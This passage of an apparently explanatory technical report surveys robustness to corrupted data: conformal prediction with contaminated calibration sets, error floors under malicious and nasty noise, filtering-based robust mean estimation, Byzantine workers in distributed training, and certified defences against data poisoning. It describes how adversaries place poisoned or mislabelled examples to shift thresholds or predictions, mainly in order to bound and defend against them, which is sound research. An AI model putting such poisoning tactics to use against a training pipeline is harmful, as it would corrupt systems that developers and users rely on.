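| 5% | 89.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 80% |

The corrected level is now α − ε, which is positive only if ε < α. If 10% of the calibration data may be corrupted in this way, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

Barber and colleagues give a more general additive bound on the loss of coverage, with no assumptions about how the points depend on one another. It adds up how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new point swaps places with each calibration point in turn. If the points are independent and each calibration point's distribution is within ε of the new point's, coverage falls by at most 2ε, since a swap affects two positions. This limit drops to ε when all the calibration points come from the same distribution.

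The additive bound can also be much the better of the two. If a test rig silently drops the hardest 0.1% of inputs, the total variation distance is 0.1% and the coverage falls by at most 0.1 points. The multiplicative bound is useless here, because Huber's mixture cannot remove inputs. (Versions of conformal prediction for Lévy–Prokhorov balls also allow for small changes to every score.)

The additive bound and weights are also useful when data drift gradually. Barber and colleagues tested their method on data about electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target, while a weighted version stayed close to it. Such weights help when the developers know which points are least trustworthy, for example because they are the oldest, but Huber's model does not specify which points those are.

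### When the new point is bad

So far we have assumed that the new point is clean. If it comes from the same mixture Q as the calibration points, they are all exchangeable and the original guarantee holds without correction. But that guarantee is only for coverage averaged over inputs from Q. With ε = 5%, the intervals could miss the true value for every contaminated input and still have 90% coverage overall.

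If the calibration data are clean and 5% of new inputs are bad, coverage on the new inputs is at least 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, by the same reasoning as for a percentile guarantee on losses. Running the method at α of about 5.3% restores the 90% guarantee.

If 5% of the points are bad in both calibration and deployment, and the two contaminating distributions may differ, coverage can fall to 0.95 × 89.5%, or 85%. The bad inputs in deployment account for the difference of 5 percentage points from the 90% coverage under a common mixture. Bad calibration points with low scores shorten the intervals, but the intervals still cover all the bad inputs in deployment if those also have low scores.

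An adversary may also alter the new input slightly instead of replacing it. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) first find a threshold that keeps coverage above 1 − α under the worst changes to the calibration data within a fixed budget. For each new input, they then bound the score that the unaltered input could have had and include every answer that might have been in that input's prediction set. Combining the two steps protects against both attacks but makes the sets larger.

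### Wrong labels in classification

In classification, the usual contamination is a wrong label. Clarkson and colleagues prove that coverage on clean labels stays at least 1 − α if the wrong label does not depend on the input once the true label is known, and if the classifier tends to give the true label a lower nonconformity score than any other label. Wrong labels then produce high scores, which make the prediction sets too large.

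They also propose Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction, a method for shrinking the sets. It requires knowing how often each true label turns into each wrong one. From these rates and the contaminated data, the method estimates how far coverage on clean labels exceeds coverage on the observed labels. It then lowers the threshold accordingly, with a safety margin for estimation error.

In simulations with five classes, 20% label noise and a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 95.1% and 98.9% of clean labels with sets of 2.7 to 3.5 classes on average. The adjusted method covered between 91.5% and 91.7% with sets of 1.5 to 3.1 classes. Its remaining excess coverage comes mostly from the safety margin, which is about 1.6 points for 10,000 calibration examples.

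They then used CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs in ten classes, labeled by online workers. The noise level depends on how one chooses among the workers' labels.

| Wrong labels | Coverage, ordinary | Classes per set | Coverage, adjusted | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 1.51 | 90.9% | 1.51 |
| 9.0% | 94.0% | 2.00 | 89.9% | 1.55 |
| 17.2% | 97.3% | 3.00 | 90.2% | 1.67 |
| 40.2% | 99.0% | 5.47 | 91.7% | 2.19 |

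(Without wrong labels the two methods are identical, so the different coverages in the first row are probably a misprint.)

With 17.2% of labels wrong, ε is well above α, so worst-case contamination would have put all ten classes into every set. The actual sets averaged three classes because many wrong labels were plausible and had moderate scores. The classifier also learned from noisy labels, which must account for part of the increase in set size. The adjusted method's sets, which should mainly reflect the classifier, grew only from 1.51 to 2.19 classes.

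The adjustment requires knowing the noise rates, an assumption Clarkson and colleagues call not very realistic. For CIFAR-10N, the rates came from comparing the workers' labels with trusted ones. If the rates are wrong, or if workers mislabel some photographs more than others of the same class, the adjusted sets may be too small. Standard conformal prediction is safer against ordinary labelling errors because its sets tend to be larger than necessary.

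### How much longer the intervals get

Clean coverage has an exact worst case, and Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding one for interval length. The longest possible interval uses the clean scores' quantile at level (1 − α)/(1 − ε), and the shortest uses the quantile at 1 − α/(1 − ε). H can produce the longest interval by putting all its scores at any sufficiently large value, and the shortest by putting them all at zero. When ε ≥ α, the interval can be arbitrarily long, but the amount it can shrink is still bounded.

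They also give a simpler bound. Contaminated calibration data move each end of the interval by at most

ε(1 − α)/((1 − ε)r₀),

where r₀ is the lowest density of the clean scores between those two quantiles. Where scores are sparse, a small change in rank moves the threshold a long way. With normal errors, α = 10% and ε = 5%, r₀ is about 0.12. The bound is then 0.39 standard deviations at each end, while the exact worst case is 0.29.

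Bad training data also change the prediction interval's length, because they change the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learning method is stable, meaning that changing k of n training points moves no prediction by more than Lk/n for some constant L. They work out L for linear quantile regression with a penalty on large coefficients. For the median, L is B²/λ, where B is the length of the longest input vector and λ is the penalty's strength. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, L is 10. If exactly 1% of the training points are bad, each prediction moves by at most 0.1 and the interval's length changes by at most 0.2. Ordinary least squares has no such L, since one extreme training point can move its predictions without limit.

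In a simple model where only the centre of the data is unknown, no choice of predictor lets split conformal prediction with absolute differences as scores avoid errors of this order. The proof does not cover other kinds of method, which might do better.

Their simulation used 5,000 training points, 5,000 calibration points and α = 10%. Every bad point had the same inputs and an outcome of −80, while clean outcomes were within a few units of zero. The change in interval length grew steadily with the share of bad training points, but it rose sharply as the share of bad calibration points approached 10%. Contaminating both sets made the intervals worse than contaminating either alone.

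The other experiments contaminated the calibration data of four real data sets in less extreme ways, such as shifting the outcomes or adding heavy-tailed noise. The prediction sets generally got longer as the share and severity of the contamination increased, often steeply near 10%. On the abalone data, their length stayed below a curve for extreme high scores over most of the range. The worst case is often pessimistic for accidental errors, but these experiments are no reason to relax it for an adversary.

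### Voting against poisoned data

An adversary who can change only a few calibration points can hardly affect average coverage. With 10,000 points, changing one moves the threshold by at most one rank. But that shift can remove a class from the prediction set for a particular input if that class's score is close to the threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the attacks in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* as the first to target conformal prediction specifically.

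*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) therefore aims to provide guarantees for individual prediction sets. The adversary may insert or delete points and flip labels, up to a fixed number of changes. Altering an input counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A set is coverage reliable if no such attack can remove a class from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one.

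Their defence divides the data into parts and takes votes. For the training data, a hash of each input, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part the example goes into. The defence trains a separate classifier on each part, and the score of a class depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it. Certificates for ordinary classifiers use the same kind of vote. Inserting or deleting one training example affects only one classifier, so with 100 classifiers it changes each vote share by at most one percentage point, but each classifier learns from only about 1% of the data.

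The calibration data are also split, and each part produces its own threshold and prediction set. The final set contains the classes that appear in enough of these sets, with the minimum number determined by a binomial distribution. With ten parts and α = 10%, a class must appear in at least eight. Inserting, deleting or relabelling a calibration point affects only one part, so two such changes cannot remove a class that appears in all ten sets, and seven cannot add a class that appears in none. With 100 parts, a class must appear in at least 86 sets, and these numbers of changes rise to 14 and 85.

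The binomial calculation treats the votes as independent. Each part has its own calibration data, but all the parts vote on the same new input, so they tend to miss an unusual input together. To enter the prediction set, a class needs a score above the eighth-lowest of the ten thresholds, which is usually higher than a typical threshold. With 10,000 calibration points and scores without ties, clean coverage is about 89.4% with ten parts and about 87% with 100. The claimed guarantee of 1 − α is therefore only approximate, and coverage falls further below it as the parts get smaller. With ten parts of nine points each, coverage is about 85%.

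Scholten and Günnemann report that clean coverage held up in their image-classification experiments and that the sets remained useful. Tied scores may have helped, since scores based on vote counts often coincide and ties increase coverage. Developers who use the method can check its clean coverage on separate trusted data and lower α if coverage is too low.

EnCP, presented by Yang and colleagues in 2026, also divides the data and takes votes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it defends against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration samples. Such votes can withstand only a small number of changes compared with the shares in Huber's model. In the example with 100 parts, 14 changed points are 0.14% of the calibration data. A bad share of 2% would be 200 points, enough to reach every part, so counting parts could not certify anything. Ordinary split conformal prediction would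 still have average coverage of at least 88%, even if the adversary could remove clean points.

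## Learning from training data of which a fraction is corrupted

Unlike bad calibration data, which distort a threshold, bad training data change the system itself. Suppose a share ε_train of the training examples (written ε in this section) is bad, and the developers want to guarantee in advance that the trained system will be wrong on at most a share τ of clean inputs. If ε is too large compared with τ, no learning method can provide this guarantee, however much data the developers collect.

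### Two explanations for the same data

Leslie Valiant introduced the usual model, malicious noise, in 1985. Each training example is corrupted with probability ε, independently of the others, and an adversary with unlimited computing power decides what the corrupted examples contain. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of clean inputs and the current state of the learning algorithm. Valiant suspected that learning is possible only if such errors are very rare. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), confirmed this for many classes of rules by proving upper limits on the ε that any algorithm can tolerate. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* gives the general limit that ε must be below τ/(1 + τ) to guarantee an error of τ.

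For example, suppose a filter must allow or block messages, and the developers know the correct decision for every type of message except one, which makes up 1.01% of clean messages. The training set contains 10,000 messages, of which an adversary controls 100. The 9,900 clean messages include about 100 of the uncertain type, all correctly labeled. The adversary makes all his messages the same type and gives them the wrong label. Whichever decision is correct, the developers see about 100 messages of that type labeled "allow" and about 100 labeled "block", so they have to guess, and a wrong guess makes the filter fail on 1.01% of clean messages. With a million training messages and the same fraction corrupted, they would see about 10,000 with each label and still have to guess.

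In general, if the disputed type has a clean share of τ, it appears with the right label in a share (1 − ε)τ of the training data and with the wrong label in a share ε. These are equal when ε = τ/(1 + τ). Solving for τ gives the error floor ε/(1 − ε), which is 1.01% for ε = 1%. A ceiling of 5% has a breakdown share of 4.76%. (A filter that tossed a coin for each disputed message would fail on about 0.5% of clean messages in both cases, so randomising halves the floor but doesn't remove it.)

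The proof that corruption forces a minimum error needs two candidate rules that disagree on a small enough share of clean inputs. If every two candidate rules disagreed on at least 10% of clean inputs, corrupting 1% of the training data would not force a minimum error. A rich class of rules, such as those a neural network can represent, nearly always contains two that are close enough.

Given enough data and computing power, developers can reach the error floor of ε/(1 − ε) by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The correct rule disagrees only with bad examples, which are a share ε of the data, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most that share. A rule that is wrong on a share e of clean inputs disagrees with at least (1 − ε)e of the data, so the chosen rule's e is at most ε/(1 − ε). Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is hard, even for monomials,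 which are rules that require several features to be present at once. Kearns and Li showed that finding an efficient algorithm for monomials that tolerates close to the largest possible share of bad examples is at least as hard as finding a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a hard problem in combinatorics.

The floor also depends on the developers having no trusted data. A thousand clean messages would contain about ten of the disputed type, enough to show how to treat it. The developers could also test the finished filter on clean data, so the floor matters most for guarantees based only on the training procedure.

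### An adversary who sees the sample

Under corrupted sampling, the adversary chooses which examples to replace, and the error floor roughly doubles. Suppose the disputed type makes up 2% of clean messages, or 200 of 10,000. The adversary relabels 100 of them, which again leaves 100 with each label, but a wrong guess now gives an error of 2%. The rule with the fewest disagreements reaches this floor too, because the adversary can hide that rule's mistakes on at most a share ε of the examples and make the correct rule look wrong on at most a share ε. The breakdown share for a 5% error ceiling is therefore 2.5%, compared with 4.76% under Huber contamination.

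When computing time is limited, the gap can be far larger. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two adversaries for polynomial-time algorithms. They proved that the two are essentially equivalent if the algorithm must work for every distribution of clean inputs. Any efficient learner that tolerates a given share of malicious noise can then be turned into one that tolerates the same share of nasty noise (corrupted sampling). In their informal statement, the error rises by a factor of only 1.01. This can't apply to target errors between the two floors, which no learner can guarantee against an adversary who chooses the examples.

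The result changes if the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, such as uniformly random inputs. For any ratio r, however large, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy with some share of malicious noise. With 1/r times as much nasty noise, no efficient algorithm can learn the same class to even 51% accuracy. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as does most cryptography.

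The efficient algorithm in this construction gets its advantage from inputs that appear with both labels. At least one of the two examples must be corrupted, which reveals something about the adversary's choices. Blanc and colleagues also study algorithms that ignore such pairs, so that adding an input once with each label never changes the result. For these algorithms, the share of corrupted examples that can be tolerated differs between the two adversaries by at most a factor of about two, and this factor is the best possible. The constructed rules show that a guarantee against malicious noise doesn't automatically carry over to the other adversary, but because they are artificial, they don't show that it usually fails.

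Raising the confidence of a guarantee is harder under nasty noise. On clean data, developers can train several models and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. An adversary who has seen the whole sample can make the bad held-out examples depend on the bad training examples, so a bad model may score best. Blanc and colleagues prove that a more careful procedure can still raise the confidence, but it needs more data.

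Their proofs build on Blanc and Valiant's theorem about adaptive and oblivious adversaries, which allows for an increase in data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, by Canonne and colleagues, had shown such an increase for testing whether a mean is zero, which takes more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one.

### Averages in many dimensions

Training a neural network usually takes many small steps, each based on an average of long lists of numbers, one per training example. To make training robust, developers need a way to estimate this average when some of the lists are corrupted.

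In one dimension, the lower bound on the error follows from the same argument as for the filter. Huber's adversary can make two clean distributions indistinguishable if the total variation distance between them is at most ε/(1 − ε). For two rules, this distance is the share of inputs on which they disagree. At ε = 1%, the adversary can do this to two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 if their means are up to 0.025 apart, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.0127 for one of them. The median's worst bias at this ε is also 0.0127, so no estimate can have a smaller worst-case bias.

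Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why obvious extensions of one-dimensional methods to many dimensions fail. Suppose each clean point has d = 10,000 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. A typical clean point then lies about √d = 100 from the mean. An adversary can set every coordinate of the bad points to 1 above the mean. Each coordinate looks unremarkable, and each bad point is also 100 from the mean, so a check that removes the bad points by distance would remove clean points too. If 1% of the points are bad, the average moves by 0.01 in each coordinate and by 0.01 × 100 = 1 in total.

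Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help. Its error can be 0.0127 in every coordinate at once, for a total of 0.0127√d:

| Dimensions | Worst error of the coordinate-wise median at ε = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 |

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can have an error of order ε√d. Tukey's multivariate median uses projections of the data onto every direction and keeps the error at order ε whatever the dimension, but computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist.

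### Filtering

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presented one of the first efficient methods whose error doesn't grow with the dimension. The method doesn't try to identify every bad point, because bad points that lie in random directions mostly cancel out. In a sample of 100 million points with 10,000 coordinates, a million bad points at distance 100 in random directions would move the average by only about 0.001. Bad points do serious damage only if many of them shift the average in the same direction, which also increases the variance in that direction.

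To move the average by δ along some direction, a share ε of bad points must lie at an average distance of δ/ε in that direction. They then add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance along it. For δ = 1 and ε = 1%, the variance rises from 1 to about 100. The filter uses this as follows:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the points that remain, and find the direction in which their variance is largest. This is the top eigenvector of the matrix.
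2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would show, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than clean data would produce, and remove those points.
4. Go back to the first step.

Suppose the million bad points in the sample of 100 million lie 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction. They shift the average by 0.05 and raise the variance in that direction to about 1.24. In clean samples of this size, random variation raises the largest variance only to about 1.02, so the direction stands out. About a million points lie more than 4 standard deviations from the mean in that direction, compared with about 6,300 for normal data. Removing them takes out every bad point and very few clean ones.

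The adversary can do better by placing his points only 2 standard deviations out. The variance is then about 1.03, which is too close to 1.02 to reveal the bad points, so the filter leaves them in the sample. But they move the average by only 0.02. The remaining error is small because points that moved the average much further would also raise the variance enough to be noticed.

The proof that the method works relies on the filter always removing more bad points than clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show that when the variance is too large and the clean data have normal tails, there is a cut-off beyond which fewer than a third of the points are clean. Each round therefore leaves a sample closer to the clean one. A version for data with heavier tails scores each point by its squared distance from the average along the chosen direction, keeps the highest ε fraction of the scores, and sets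 the rest to zero. It then removes every point whose score is above a random threshold between zero and the highest score. On average this removes at least as many bad points as clean ones. Every round removes at least the point with the highest score, so the process must end.

If the largest variance in the final sample is 1 + λ, any remaining bad points can have moved the average by at most about √(ελ), in addition to the floor. For λ = 0.04 and ε = 1%, that is 0.02. Developers can check the final sample by computing λ, but they have to assume ε and the behaviour of the clean data.

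*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that the original thresholds were so cautious that a naive implementation failed to remove any outliers in many realistic cases. With tighter analysis and tuning, the method scaled to hundreds of dimensions and recovered a map of Europe from contaminated genetic data.

### What the clean data must look like

The error floor depends on what the developers can assume about the clean data. The table gives the order of the error, without constant factors, and its value for two corrupted fractions. In every row, the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, and in the first three rows the covariance is known.

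| Assumption about clean data | Error order | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% | Sample size order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 | d/ε² |
| Tails as thin as the normal's | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 | 0.0003 | d/ε² |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Bounded variance only | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | d/ε |

Efficient methods achieve the error in every row except the first. For normal data, the filter has an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)). A refinement reduces this to order ε if the adversary can only add points. If the adversary can also remove them, a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms is evidence that no efficient method can do better than the filter. At ε = 1%, the extra factor √(log(1/ε)) is about two.

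The assumption about the tails matters more. Suppose 99% of the observed values are 0 and 1% are 10. They may all be clean, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.99, or the clean values may all be 0 and the adversary may have added the 10s. Bounded variance allows both explanations, and their means differ by 0.1, which is √ε for ε = 0.01. Thin tails would rule out the first explanation, because values of 10 would then be far too rare.

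Reducing the corrupted fraction ε also lowers the error floor by less when the assumption about the data is weaker. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 cuts the floor by a factor of 100 for normal data, but by a factor of only 10 under bounded variance. Bounded variance is the safer assumption for training data, where rare but genuine examples can be extreme.

### From averages to trained models

An example's gradient has one coordinate for each of the model's parameters, which shows how a small change in that parameter would change the loss on that example. An ordinary training step follows the average of these gradients. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to the gradients after training instead of at every step. It first trains the model as usual on all the data. It then computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, subtracts the average gradient,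 and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Each example's score is the square of its difference's component in that direction. Sever removes some of the highest-scoring examples, using a random threshold, and trains again. It stops when a round removes nothing.

Sever's guarantee assumes that the gradients of clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. With probability at least 9/10, Sever finds a point where the slope of the clean loss is at most of order σ√ε, the rate in the bounded-variance row of the table. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the parameters lie within a distance r of the origin, the clean loss at that point is also within order σ√ε·r of the best possible.

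The loss of a neural network is not convex, so its slope can be small at a poor local minimum where the error rate is high. The theorem therefore doesn't give a ceiling τ for a network, although the method still runs.

The experiments in 2018 used much smaller models than today's. On a spam data set made from Enron emails, 1% bad examples raised the test error from 3% to 7.4% with Sever (7.3% in one passage of the paper), and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with other ways of handling outliers. In a drug-design task with 10% bad examples, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever, between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, and 1.23 on clean data. These are good results for the time, but the 1% of bad emails still more than doubled the error. The theory allows an adversary to replace examples, while the adversary in the experiments could only add them. The errors were also measured against particular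 attacks, and a better attack might have done more damage.

### Networks that do not break down

*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) also applies the classical breakdown point to neural networks that predict a number. Training them by least squares has an asymptotic breakdown point of zero, for much the same reason as the mean. Minimizing absolute errors instead doesn't fix this in general, because bad points with extreme inputs can still pull the fit toward them.

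Their alternative, called rRNet, minimises a loss based on the β-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions with a tuning parameter β between 0 and 1. With normal errors of standard deviation σ, an example with residual r pulls on the fit in proportion to

r · exp(−βr²/(2σ²)).

At β = 0 the exponential factor is 1 and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. At β = 0.5 the factor is 0.78 for a residual of one standard deviation, 0.11 for three and 0.002 for five, so the most extreme examples have very little influence. A larger β protects better against corruption but uses clean data less efficiently. Ghosh and Jana prove that the asymptotic breakdown point is 50% for every positive β, against most contaminating distributions of practical interest.

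This 50% is compatible with the limit of 4.76% for a ceiling of 5%, because it rules out only arbitrarily large errors. The result also assumes that the clean data follow the network's own model plus random noise. It applies to the estimate that minimizes the loss, but the training algorithm is only proved to converge to a stationary point, and a network's loss can have many of these. The result gives developers a good reason to prefer this loss when a few outcomes may be wildly wrong, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

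### Contamination that more data can remove

The error floors described so far exist because H can be any distribution. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studies a more restricted adversary, who chooses a shift for each corrupted point. As in Efron's two-groups model, the point then receives noise from the same distribution as the clean points.

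Because the noise has the same distribution at every point, its effect can be removed. For any frequency ω, the average of exp(2πiωx) over the observed points is the product of a factor that depends only on the noise and a factor that depends only on the shifts. If the developers know the noise distribution, they can divide by the noise factor. The remaining factor would be exactly exp(2πiωμ) if every point had the clean mean μ, and a corrupted fraction ε can change it by at most 2ε. A wrong candidate for μ gives a different value at some frequencies, so the developers can check those frequencies and reject every candidate that is too far from μ.

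The required sample size depends on how quickly the noise factor shrinks at high frequencies, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies random error. For normal noise in one dimension, a target error t requires a sample size that grows exponentially in (ε/t)², where ε is the corrupted fraction. Reducing the error to ε/10 therefore makes the exponent of order 100, which is impractical. For Laplace noise, about ε²/t⁴ points are enough, up to constants and logarithms, and for uniform noise, about 1/t.

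For some noise distributions, even unlimited data can't remove the error. If the noise factor is exactly zero above some frequency, as it is for noise with density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², the adversary can completely hide a small enough shift. But the method's main weakness in training is its assumption that the bad points contain the right noise, which someone who poisons data on purpose has no reason to add. Against such an attacker, the error floor of order ε still applies.

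### Machines that misbehave during training

When many machines train a model together, the corrupted fraction can be a fraction of the machines instead of the examples. At each step, a central server sends the current parameters to n workers, each worker returns a gradient computed from its own data, and the server combines the gradients. Suppose f of the workers are corrupted. With data poisoning, these workers follow the procedure but compute their gradients from corrupted data, which must be chosen before training starts. With Byzantine failures, they can send anything at any step and can see all the messages that the other workers send.

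Earlier work found that both threats harm the model's fit to the honest workers' training data to a similar degree. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the threats differ in how much they harm its performance on new data. The paper measures this by stability, which is how much the model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples tends to do worse on new data than on its training data.

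Their analysis centres on a server that averages the n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance in any direction, a close relative of the filter. Poisoned data add an instability of order f/(n − f), while Byzantine workers add one of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when at least a third of the workers misbehave. For 15 workers, leaving out constants:

| Misbehaving workers out of 15 | Poisoned data | Byzantine failures |
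|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

Suppose the attack involves five Byzantine workers and ten honest ones, and the model has a single parameter. Five honest workers report a gradient of +C and the other five report −C, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine workers all send 2C. The ten gradients with the smallest variance are now the five at 2C and the five at +C, so the server discards the honest workers at −C and uses an average of 1.5C. If one honest training example changes, the Byzantine workers notice it in the messages and send an enormous number instead. The server then discards them and gets an average close to 0. Changing one example therefore determines whether the model moves a long way at each step or barely at all.

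Poisoned workers can't do this because their gradients come from the real loss function, which never produces a gradient larger than C in this example, and because they can't react to what happens during training. Both threats can distort the direction of a step about equally, so the fit to the training data suffers similarly.

Boudou and colleagues prove the gap in rates between Byzantine attacks and poisoning only when at least a third of the workers misbehave (f ≥ n/3). In a simulation with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks also did more harm than the worst poisoning when fewer than a third misbehaved, but it remains open whether the gap in that case is more than a constant factor. The simulation uses the artificial data from the proof, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show how large the gap is for realistic models.

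Developers can use cryptography to reduce the stronger threat to the weaker one. Zero-knowledge proofs let a worker show that its updates match the data it committed to at the start, without revealing that data. A worker that must provide these proofs can no longer send arbitrary numbers or change its behaviour halfway through. It can still commit to poisoned data, so the server also needs a training method that tolerates bad examples.

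## Certificates against a fixed number of poisoned training examples

The error floors for learning from corrupted data depend on the corrupted share of the training set and apply to the average over clean inputs. A pointwise certificate instead covers a single prediction and a fixed number of corrupted examples. It might guarantee that the system would give the same answer to an input if an adversary had added or removed up to 25 training examples. The certificate needs no assumption about P or H because it compares training sets, not distributions.

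### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first such certificate for neural networks against arbitrary insertions and deletions. (The conformal method of Scholten and Günnemann uses the same kind of vote.) It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of parts k and a hash function that turns each training example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing this number by k determines the example's part.
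2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in a fixed order.
3. Let every model vote on the new input. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's, halve the difference and round down.

An example's part must depend only on the example itself. If the developers assigned examples to parts in turn, one insertion at the front would move every later example to another part and could change all the models. They also fix the seed and the order of examples so that identical parts always produce identical models.

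Suppose a system that sorts messages by topic splits its training data into 100 parts and trains one model on each. For one message, 70 models vote "billing", 20 vote "complaint" and 10 vote for other topics. Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from "billing" to "complaint" and narrows the gap of 50 by two. After 24 such changes the count is 46 to 44, and after 25 it is 45 to 45. The certificate is 25 if "billing" wins ties and 24 if it doesn't.

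Altering an example counts as two changes, as in the conformal version, so the certificate covers only 12 altered examples. If the adversary can change only labels, the developers can assign examples to parts by input alone. A relabelled example then stays in its part and changes at most one vote.

The certificate also applies when the data are already poisoned. If at most 24 of the developers' examples are poisoned insertions, removing them would not change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

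### What the vote costs

The margin can't exceed k, so k parts can certify at most k/2 changes. But each model is trained on only 1/k of the data, which makes it weaker, and the predictions of weaker models agree less often. Levine and Feizi's results show both effects. The certified count in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified prediction.

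| Training data | Parts | Certified count | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 5 | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
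| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 35.6% | 55.9% |

The 509 changes on MNIST are 0.85% of the training set, while the nine on CIFAR-10 are 0.018%. Using more parts on CIFAR-10 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate. Certificates are much larger if only the labels can be wrong, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, this version certified against 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89% accurate on clean data.

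Certificates for single inputs also bound the average failure rate. Suppose a system's predictions are correct and certified against 25 changes on 9,800 of 10,000 clean test inputs. No attack of up to 25 changes can make it fail on any of those 9,800, so its failure rate on clean inputs is at most the exact binomial limit of 2.25%, and this bound holds for all such attacks at once. By the same reasoning, the certified count of nine for CIFAR-10 guarantees only that the failure rate is at most about 50%.

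The counts in the table are from 2020, and later work has tried to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each example, so each model has more training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that one bad label is always enough to change a model's vote. If it took three wrong labels to change any model's vote in the message example, the adversary would need about 75 wrong labels instead of 25. When the models were robust, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many. The exact calculation is for sufficiently wide networks, though, and the paper calls for certificates that work at finite width.

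Small data sets remain a problem. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of a small citation network into 100 parts reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. Extra training steps that predict missing links and labels raised it to between 70% and 80%. But when the adversary could change both labels and links, hardly any predictions on the smaller data sets had a usable certificate against even one bad label or link.

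*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor. The training set can be split into roughly N/n parts that are each large enough to learn the task, so partition and vote would be within a constant factor of the best possible method, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is right, collecting more data for a fixed task raises the tolerable number of poisoned examples in proportion. A system that needs nearly all of its data to perform well could tolerate only a few, because N/n is then close to one.

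### Bounding every training run

A second approach leaves the training method unchanged and bounds its possible results. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region that contains every set of parameters that training could produce under the allowed changes to the data. In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each parameter.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.1, each batch has 100 examples, and training clips every gradient to between −1 and 1. If one example in each batch may be poisoned, it can change the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002. After the first step, the interval of possible parameter values extends 0.002 to either side of the normal value. In the second step, the gradients of the clean examples are also uncertain, because they depend on the parameter. The interval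 widens by another 0.002 on each side, plus whatever this uncertainty adds. After training, a prediction is certified if the model predicts the same class for every parameter value in the interval.

This method is sound, meaning it never certifies a prediction that an allowed attack could change. But it is incomplete, since it can fail to certify safe predictions. The intervals combine the worst cases of different steps and parameters even when no single attack could cause them all. They get wider with more layers and longer training, and may become too wide to guarantee anything. Larger batches help because they dilute the effect of each poisoned example.

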